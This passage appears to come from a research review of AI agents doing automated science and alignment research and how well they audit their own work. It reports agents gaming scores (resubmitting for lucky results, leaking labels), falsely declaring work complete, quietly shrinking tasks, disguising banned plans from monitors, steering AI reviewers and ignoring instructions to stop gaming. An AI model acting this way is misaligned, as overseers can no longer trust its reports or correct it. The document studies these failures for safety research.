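To check whether the failures were specific to Opus 4.8 or to OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's Codex software. Whenever the agent stopped early, another GPT-5.6 Sol session reviewed the paper, and the agent resumed work using the review. The reviewing sessions again rejected the paper, which the researchers considered appropriate. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. But it found and used a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the first TabPFN agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result rather than inventing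 a positive one.

The evidence comes from only two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. A fault in OpenClaw forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context. The papers were about equally poor despite this difference, so the resets probably weren't the main problem. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. The team plans to test more papers and newer models but does not appear to have published any results yet.

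Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that an older model's score on research tests is a poor guide to how a newer one will perform, and cites gains on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows. However, those tasks involve work like analysing data and running simulations, which is closer to what Opus 4.8 already did well than to deciding when to abandon a study.

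*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Fujimura had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol choose a question and write a paper in each of five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analyses from the stored records and reviewed the drafts. The agents adopted 29 of Claude's 40 findings in full and 11 in part. One draft reported that satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. The agent had planned a check with scrambled data, which changed the results about as much as the real data did. The abstract still presented the improvement, which broke a rule the agent had written before it saw the results. After the review, the agent changed the claim itself, as the TabPFN agent had failed to do, and wrote that it had not established any improvement due to the satellite data.

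Fujimura's agents also received criticism from GPT-6 Astra before their main experiments. They never changed their research question in response, but in every run they changed what they compared or measured. One agent had planned to calibrate and test its method against the same map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. It switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew. Redesigning a study takes much less work at this stage than after days of experiments, which may partly explain why these agents did it and the agents in the shadow evaluations did not.

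The two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. Fujimura's agents were newer, chose their own questions partly for feasibility, and had a reviewer from another company that could see their records. It is also unclear whether all 40 of the reviewer's findings were right. The agents were more selective about the early criticism, rejecting 30 of 119 points. No human expert has graded the five papers, and nobody checked whether the final versions had fixed the problems.

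## Agents that judged their own unfinished papers complete

In the shadow evaluations, reviewers kept telling the agents that their papers were not ready. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to make this judgement themselves. It gave nine AI models 15 open research questions, and they produced 135 papers. Whenever an agent stopped work, a program restarted it and prompted it to assess its paper.

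### The questions and the three conditions

Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed follow-up studies to their own papers. Nobody had yet published these follow-ups. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One study was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Agents received the original paper with its code and data, ran the experiments and wrote the follow-up. They could use the internet and had no time limit.

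The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up would need to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading checklists, which the scientists corrected in 112 places. A paper has to meet three conditions: integrity (its claims match the code and the logs), completeness (the agent has delivered all the required files and records) and sufficiency (the work reaches the standard the scientist set). Each task description states all the requirements, so an agent reviewing its own paper could check it against them.

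GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a checklist item if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. To test this judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which model wrote which. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The checklists covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those. This is good evidence that the judge finds the faults experts find. The test didn't measure how often the judge reports faults that don't exist, and it didn't directly test the integrity verdicts.

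*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the benchmark's published records and found that the integrity verdict differed between the four gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers. But GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, because it was also one of the nine models tested.

### Restarting the agents

In early trials, agents often stopped before their papers were finished, so Lee and colleagues used a relaunch loop, which programmers call the "Ralph Wiggum loop". When an agent ended its session, the program restarted it in the same workspace and had it assess the work there. If the agent judged its paper complete, the process ended. Otherwise it kept working, for up to five rounds. An agent that overrates its paper in this self-audit loses the chance to improve it.

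The restarts did lead to some real repairs. After announcing that one paper was "verified end to end", Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that a table listed only 17 of the method's 27 components. It later wrote that reading the whole finished paper had turned up nine substantive errors that its text searches had missed. In another project, Claude Opus 5 used its last retry to remove from the introduction a claimed benefit that its own results contradicted.

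Even so, none of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The judge found that 90 papers didn't match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work the agent had never done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it passed on integrity but fell short of the scientist's standard.

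Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 papers. A missing file is easy to notice but can't always be fixed in a late review. For example, some tasks required a dated plan written before the experiments ran. An agent that notices afterwards that the plan is missing can only admit it or run the experiments again.

The integrity results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of items | Average share of items passed | Median running time |
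|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 19.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 hours |

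### An agent that trusted its own faulty checker

In one project, Claude Fable 5 reviewed its work repeatedly but missed that four planned experiments had never started. It had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments in the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, with no missing outputs. In later reviews, the agent relied on the program again without comparing it with the plan, so those reviews could not expose the mistake.

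*LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, describes a run checker that avoids this problem by starting from the declared plan. The checker matches each run to the plan using the run's recorded settings, never an agent's report, and lists any planned model that has no run. A similar check would have listed Fable's four missing experiments.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake on a task that required results for two layouts of quantum hardware. It checked that the results for one layout existed, then recorded a pass for both. GLM-5.3 ran 21 checks on one paper, including whether the file had 11 pages, and declared the paper finished when all of them passed. The task required the paper to describe its full method before its results, but the paper did not do this, and none of the checks tested for it.

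Lee and colleagues call this lenient self-verification, which means accepting a limited check as proof that a broader requirement is met. They looked for it and two other weaknesses in the logs of 64 papers:

| Weakness | What the agent does | Logs (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient self-verification | Accepts a check that is too narrow, or a result that the evidence contradicts | 58 |
| Insufficient backtracking | Recognises an unmet requirement but writes it up instead of fixing it | 34 |
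| Self-directed scope reduction | Replaces required work with something smaller, without permission | 21 |

The researchers chose these categories in advance. Claude Opus 5 searched the logs for possible examples, and three of the researchers checked each one. They agreed immediately on 156 of the 192 judgements and settled the other 36 by discussion.

The figure of 58 overstates how often an error survived, because it includes mistakes that the agent later corrected. In one project, Claude Fable 5 announced that all its planned runs were complete while 12 were still going, then noticed and let them finish. An agent can also backtrack too little and still report its results honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed a target and did worse than the existing one on three further materials, then wrote a paper around those results. Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, it reported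 a shortfall when it could have tried another approach, but reporting a shortfall does not overstate a finding.

Scope reduction is more worrying when the agent then declares the reduced work complete. One task called for an experiment with 64 image filters. Nobody had set a deadline, but GLM-5.3 estimated that the full set of runs would take 30 hours, and used only 16 filters with fewer and smaller images. It then recorded that the experiment had met all the criteria.

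### Whether the all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the problem

A paper fails on integrity if it fails any one of its roughly 18 integrity items. An agent that satisfied each item 90% of the time, independently, would pass all 18 in only 15% of its papers. At 98% per item, it would pass all 18 in 70% of them. A modest difference in accuracy, like the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore becomes a large difference in pass rates.

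It does not explain most of the failures, though. The judge marked 469 integrity items as failed, about four for each of the 114 failing papers. If papers had to pass only 90% of the items, which usually allows one failure, 104 would still fail.

Using a different judge would change the result more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same checklists. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one of the six that GPT-6 Astra had passed. If those rates held for all 135 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 would fail about 84. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and not random. Nobody has established which judge grades more like a human expert.

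The failures also vary in seriousness. One agent claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when it had run nine, an error that would rarely mislead anyone. Another described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never used, which could mean that the simulation did not test the idea at all. It is still reasonable to count both when testing self-audit, because the first agent had the logs and needed no scientific skill to change "ten" to "nine".

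Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of the wrong numbers are better described as careless reporting. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, an agent reported the existing method's result as its own method's, or a single run's result as the average of several. After adjusting for how they had chosen the numbers, they estimated that such mix-ups made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. The judge also rarely found overt cheating, such as typing a result into the code instead of computing it. Wrong numbers mislead readers either way, but the distinction matters for self-audit because an agent that only searches its files for a number will usually find it, even when the number belongs to a different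 experiment.

No paper met all three conditions, but this is weaker evidence about self-correction than the integrity results because it also depends on whether the research succeeded. Twelve papers met at least 90% of the items on the scientist's standard. Some failures may not have been the agent's fault. For example, one of Claude Opus 5's projects did not include reference data that the task was supposed to supply, and the rules forbade generating new data.

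### What the gap between models suggests

Claude Opus 5 passed an average of 59.5% of integrity items and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, which suggests that integrity can improve quickly from one model to the next. But the improvement has not been steady, since Claude Opus 5 scored below the older Claude Opus 4.8.

GPT-6 Astra's lead probably isn't due only to a judge favouring its own work. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the papers, it marked 1.3% of the integrity items as failed for OpenAI's models, 8.1% for Anthropic's and 23.9% for the open models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program, which uses no AI model, to trace each number in a paper to the right entry in the agent's result files. On average it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other models. These percentages are minimums because the program misses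 many correct numbers, and GPT-6 Astra's figure is based on only four of its papers.

Those four papers also contained few checkable numbers, about 28 each, compared with about 236 in each of Claude Opus 5's papers. An agent that reports fewer numbers has fewer chances to get one wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 4.8's papers both averaged about 104, yet six of Sol's passed on integrity and none of Opus 4.8's did.

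Claude Opus 5.5's improvement is less certain. The program confirmed only 14% of the model's numbers, about the same share as for models that never passed on integrity. The judge has only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it mostly checks the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 may report those results correctly while many of its other numbers remain hard to trace.

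It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from better self-audit. A paper can pass because the agent caught its errors or because it made few. The log study offers some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol checked its work more strictly, since it found lenient self-verification in six of that model's 12 logs and in all 52 from the other models it covered. But the study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The software around the models also differed, and the completion check in the relaunch loop much more often failed to run for some of the Claude agents than for others. Some agents may therefore have had fewer chances to review their work.

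More working time does not appear to make up for a weaker model. The slowest models were among the least accurate, and longer runs of the same model scored no better on integrity than shorter ones. Harder questions may take longer, which could hide some benefit of extra time, but the results give little reason to expect an agent to find a fault in its own check by working longer.

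## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, whose work could be scored

The agents that wrote the 135 papers got no outside assessment of their research while they worked. Anthropic has run two studies in which agents did alignment research and a program scored every attempt, so the agents could see whether an idea had worked. A score lets an agent find out that it is wrong, but the agent may also learn to raise the score without doing the research.

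### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from examples labeled by a weak one. The weak model mislabels many of the examples. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without learning those mistakes.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents searched for better ways to do this. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher was a small open model with about 0.5 billion weights, and the student had about 4 billion.

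The measure of success was "performance gap recovered" (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher and an ideally trained student that a method closes. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher, "weak" is the teacher's own performance, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 65% gives a PGR of 0.25 (5/20), matching the teacher's 60% gives 0, and 57% gives −0.15.

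Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a remote server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. With the invented figures above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

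The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test data into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

### How the agents gamed the measure

Some agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Two further tasks, judging whether maths answers and code were correct, were especially easy to game. The last column of this table is partly inference, because Wen and colleagues report only that shortcuts in the maths and coding data also worked on a second test set, which had maths problems from a different source and harder coding problems.

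| What agents did | Why it raised the score | Would different test data expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the most common answer to each maths problem as correct | It usually was correct | No, the shortcut worked there too |
| Grouped pieces of code by the AI model that had written them | Some models' code was right more often | No, for the same reason |
| Ran the code against tests | The tests showed whether it worked | Probably not, as agents could run the new code too |
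| Trained with many random seeds (starting points) and kept the luckiest result | Chance moves scores up and down | Probably, as luck does not carry over |
| Changed one prediction at a time and watched the score | A rise or fall gave away the correct label | Yes, if agents could not query the new labels |

The researchers detected these tricks and disqualified the gamed entries, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. Neither account describes an agent reporting another agent's cheating, although the agents could read each other's findings and code.

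None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic concluded that automated research needs evaluations that the agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect the methods as well as the results. The table supports inspecting the methods, because anyone who saw only the score would think running the code was an excellent method.

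### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat replies because that task was harder to game, then tried two of the resulting methods on maths and code, changing only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. This method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at judging code.

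The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the full study describes a method that had scored 0.78, so the one that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgements too crudely. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on.

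These tests narrowed the claim considerably. The agents had found a method that nearly closed the gap for one pair of small models on one kind of data and helped on two others, but they had not found one that improved a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deceiving people or giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and received a score.

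The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed, averaged over three to five public benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and then takes a root, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving on one benchmark alone.

The design also made the April tricks harder to repeat. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. One AI monitor read their code before each run, and another checked that the code matched the agents' written description. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

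The best methods passed several checks that the agents could not optimise for. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

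Other checks showed that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to related ones. When a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two related benchmarks that the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

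The improvement on deception was also smaller in the audit than on the benchmarks. The agents' winning method closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the Petri rating only from 7.5 to about 5.7, 28% of the way to the best possible rating of 1. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. A method from the middle of the rankings did just as well in the audit, at 5.4, so the agents' further work to reach the top brought no measurable gain in honesty. On sycophancy, a method the researchers had required to be novel beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training.

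The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities needs a similar qualification. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test was small, so it rejected a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the test rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

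In a separate week-long run, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a larger model. The best version that passed the researchers' automatic checks scored 21.6. The checks rejected the highest-scoring version, which reached 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The invented chatbot paper had the same flaw, since refusals counted as truthful answers, but here the researchers had set up a test for it in advance.

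The agents could not have made most of these corrections, because they never saw the hidden benchmark or the main audits. Their written descriptions also contained no results, to stop them from inventing a rationale afterwards. The study therefore provides little evidence of whether they would have overstated their findings in a paper.

Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus, which had Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet was optimising the Petri rating, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

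### Agents that caught other agents cheating

In the August study, AI monitors read the agents' logs after the runs, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that reviewed proposals (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its ranking, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

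Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. However, there is evidence that current monitors miss a lot of cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 169 logs of AI research that contained cheating, including logs from a task based on the April study, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and honest commands wrongly flagged. Finding the exact commands is harder than flagging a whole log, since the typical log had 264 commands, only one of which involved cheating. The researchers had inserted most of the cheating into honest logs, so real cheating may be easier or harder to find.

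### Organon and its faulty tools

The clearest examples of agents correcting themselves come from a system unrelated to alignment. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, gave an agent up to 100 attempts at each of 21 tasks, such as solving programming-contest puzzles, speeding up code for graphics processors and packing circles into a square. The agent could not change the official scoring program, but between rounds it could rewrite nearly everything else, including how it chose which programs to improve and how it tested them.

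In every run, the agent found at least one fault in its own tools or earlier changes. On one puzzle, a rule meant to keep the best programs kept the five weakest instead. The agent noticed that strong programs had disappeared while a weak one survived. It fixed the rule and restored a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from that program. On another puzzle, a check for programs that had got worse never flagged any, because it counted any legal output as a completed solution. The corrected check showed that a new program completed twelve fewer parts of the puzzle than its predecessor.

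The agent also questioned one of its own good results. It had recorded one program as 3.29 times faster than the standard version, but four repeat measurements gave 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. It concluded that a single measurement was unreliable and began ranking programs by the average of repeated measurements. Some of the agents in Anthropic's August study had used the same kind of random variation to get a higher score.

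In 12 of the 21 runs, the agent undid a change it had made earlier. For one puzzle, it had assigned some of the work to a different model, but it switched back after ten attempts produced no improvement and took more than twice as long.

The agent missed an error in a task on reordering data. A calculation that compared opportunities to improve speed had the wrong sign, so the agent put too little effort into speed. The run's score still rose from 0.676 to 0.737, which may be why the agent never noticed. Ahmed and colleagues analysed only one run per task and caution that the improvements after a correction may have had other causes.

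### What made correction possible

Organon's agent had a score it couldn't alter and detailed records of what its tools had done. It could infer from a poor score that something was wrong, but it often needed the records to find out what. For example, it used the list of surviving programs to discover that the survival rule was backwards, which it couldn't have learned from the score alone.

Li and colleagues describe more faults that can't be detected from a score. They had an agent build tests for other research agents, and had separate sessions of the same model review the tests. One test's answers had leaked into files that the test-taker could read, and the near-perfect scores looked just like those from a test that was too easy. In another case, a file that the agent had listed as a textbook chapter was a copy of a university website's home page. The reviewers found both faults by reading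 the files, so this self-audit was successful.

Incentives matter as well as evidence. Organon's faults mostly lowered the score, so the agent had a reason to look for them. The April tricks raised the score, and an agent that exposed its own tricks would have scored lower. A score therefore encourages an agent to correct errors that make its work look worse, but not overstated findings, which make it look better. Organon's repeat measurements are a partial exception, though a more accurate ranking still helped the agent choose which programs to develop next.

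### Alignment questions that have no score

Nobody can safely test whether a model would deceive its developers in a high-stakes situation by putting it in one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers must therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour they care about. That judgement is itself hard to supervise. The August result on deception shows how easily it can go wrong, even with numerical scores. The researchers discovered that the top method did no better on honesty than a middling one only because they had a second measure, which the agents had not optimised.

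Records are useful even without a score. If an agent claims it repeated an experiment ten times but ran it only nine times, the log can be used to catch the error. But the log can't show whether the experiment was a good test of deception. The success of self-correction in Organon is therefore a reason to expect agents to get better at reporting what they did, but a much weaker reason to trust their conclusions about what their results mean for safety.

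Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help close this gap. If a strong model can learn to judge correctly from flawed supervision, people might be able to train agents to judge research that they judge imperfectly themselves. But Wen and colleagues could measure progress only because they had the correct labels. Nobody has those labels for a hard-to-supervise task, so developers would have to predict whether a training method carries over to it without checking directly, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. In April, one of the agents' two best methods made performance worse when the researchers moved it from chat replies to code, and they knew this only because they could score the result.

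## What agents admit when asked directly about their work

When no program can score a piece of research, a supervisor can still ask the agent whether it did the work properly. Its answer is often more honest than its written report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, described this pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, often without supervision, and many of the results were hard to check.

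### Agents that said they had finished

Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of a large task undone and then announced that it had finished. Greenblatt gave it a small project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", a model's failure to infer that B is A after learning that A is B. The agent often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it in its report, and it tended to skip those that were harder to do and harder for a program to check. But when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't.

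Opus 4.6 abandoned fewer tasks but cheated more, perhaps because Greenblatt was giving it harder tasks. In one project, several agents tried different ways of raising a score, and he had another agent merge their methods. One method was blatant cheating, but the merging agent didn't mention this, so he wasted time having it tune the combined result. The agent told him about the cheating as soon as he asked.

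In another case, an agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw immediately.

These look like cases of unwillingness rather than inability. However, a question about issues may prompt the agent to look for them for the first time, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it knew of the flaw when it reported. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour comes from a lack of ability. The evidence is clearer for an agent that he asked to set up new computers. Its script printed error messages, but the agent told him the job was done. He found the fault when he tried to use the machines, and when asked, the agent knew that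 the script had failed.

Asking an agent about its work does not always reveal problems. Greenblatt wrote software that kept an agent from ending its session until it printed a sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when it was false. Doing so let it stop working, whereas it had nothing obvious to gain from answering his other questions falsely. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude, repeatedly asked it to look for mistakes until it found no more. He then discovered that it had left one of three required sources of error out of a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look better. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

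### Write-ups that misled AI reviewers

A supervisor who can't question every agent might have another AI session do it. Greenblatt found that a separate session gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions. On harder work, the agent's write-up often misled the reviewer. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because agents that cheated achieved less but had results that looked more impressive.

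The agents under review also sometimes gave the reviewers they launched instructions that led to a milder review. When a reviewer complained that something was missing, the agents often replied that it was a documented limitation or that time had run out, although nobody had set a time limit. Reviewers often accepted these replies. The agents were much more responsive when a human merely hinted that something needed doing.

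Greenblatt tried combinations of prompts and reviewers designed for particular problems. He estimates that they solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He had to use his own judgement to design them, and he expects a general-purpose arrangement to do worse. Reviewers caught more cheating when he told them what kind to look for, so for the invented chatbot paper, "check how the script scores refusals" is a better instruction than "review this paper critically". But a person can only write such a specific instruction if they already suspect the problem.

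### Training that rewards apparent success

Greenblatt speculates that the agents have learned to make their work look successful. If the grader in reinforcement learning can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second usually takes less effort. Training would then strengthen habits such as skipping the awkward parts, listing everything that went well and mentioning failures only in passing. He doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive, and compares their behaviour to motivated reasoning in people.

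*Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, offers a little evidence that a single general tendency may cause several kinds of bad behaviour, from gaming a coding task to answering confidently about a software tool that does not exist. But it does not rule out another shared cause, such as the developer's priorities.

In April 2026 Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would virtually disappear at 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought the behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. The uneven integrity results of later Claude models on the 135 papers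 give mixed evidence so far.

Commenters mostly accepted Greenblatt's observations but disagreed about how to interpret them. In the discussion beneath *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company wrote that the behaviour was more common than they had realised, but that the post left out some good news. The employee said that a few years ago, many researchers expected that models this capable might scheme against their developers or deliberately hide their mistakes, whereas current models generally admit mistakes when asked, which makes the problem easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes, but he was less sure that they never cover anything up, because he doubted that anyone would know if it happened very rarely. The evidence also changed his views only slightly, since he had never thought scheming likely at this level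 of ability.

Another commenter objected to his remark that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". The commenter argued that a manager who sees a hundred new employees make the same mistake once does not conclude that all young people are dishonest. This is a fair objection to the label, but new employees learn from the mistake, while the model starts its next session with no memory of the correction, so a supervisor has to keep asking.

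Others thought companies would fix the problem because customers also dislike unfinished work. Greenblatt expects this commercial pressure to help with faults that are easy to notice. He is more sceptical about conceptual safety research, where companies have weaker incentives and nobody can quickly tell good work from bad.

### Three research runs at Arcadia Impact

Greenblatt asked his questions when something seemed wrong. In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described a way to ask such questions routinely. In each of the team's automated research runs, four to six Claude agents worked on the same problem, typically for about 16 hours, and together submitted a couple of hundred findings. A program scored each submission on a measure hidden from the agents and posted the result on a leaderboard. The agents could read each other's submissions.

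From time to time, the researchers branched an agent's conversation and asked the branch what it was trying to achieve, which they call a check-in. Another model then compared the agent's stated goal and behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and scored the agent from 0, for pursuing only the measurement, to 100, for pursuing the intended result.

In one run, agents had to teach a model invented concepts, such as a bundle of a colour, an animal and a shape, without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But when asked at check-ins, the agents openly described behaviour that made the run look less successful. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public measure was uninformative and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden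 measure was mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. The researchers found these incidents by looking at when the check-in scores dropped.

In the most successful run, the agents were supposed to train a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The measure turned out to be useless because submissions reached the top of the scale almost immediately. Unable to raise their scores further, the agents made harder tests of their own and used them to develop a method that survived random further training. Much the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent. The researchers think the agents did better research because they could no longer focus on raising their scores. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the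 run went on, so the researchers had trouble verifying even work that seemed reasonable.

The remaining task had no clear measure of quality. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and AI judges scored the post. The agents soon worked out how the judges behaved and noticed that the same text could get different scores. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and all the agents were resubmitting identical text in the hope of a new high score. The researchers told them to go back to research, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run, which used a different Claude model, lasted longer and had no interventions, ended in much the same way.

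The researcher had written off that second run, but the check-ins showed some real work in it. After a restart cleared its earlier conversation from its context, one agent stopped resubmitting its rivals' entries and began collecting data from a forum where alignment researchers publish. When it then lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. This suggests that the accumulated history of a contest, as well as the instruction to maximise the score, can push an agent towards gaming the score. This is only one agent, though, and the researchers caution that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged misconduct.

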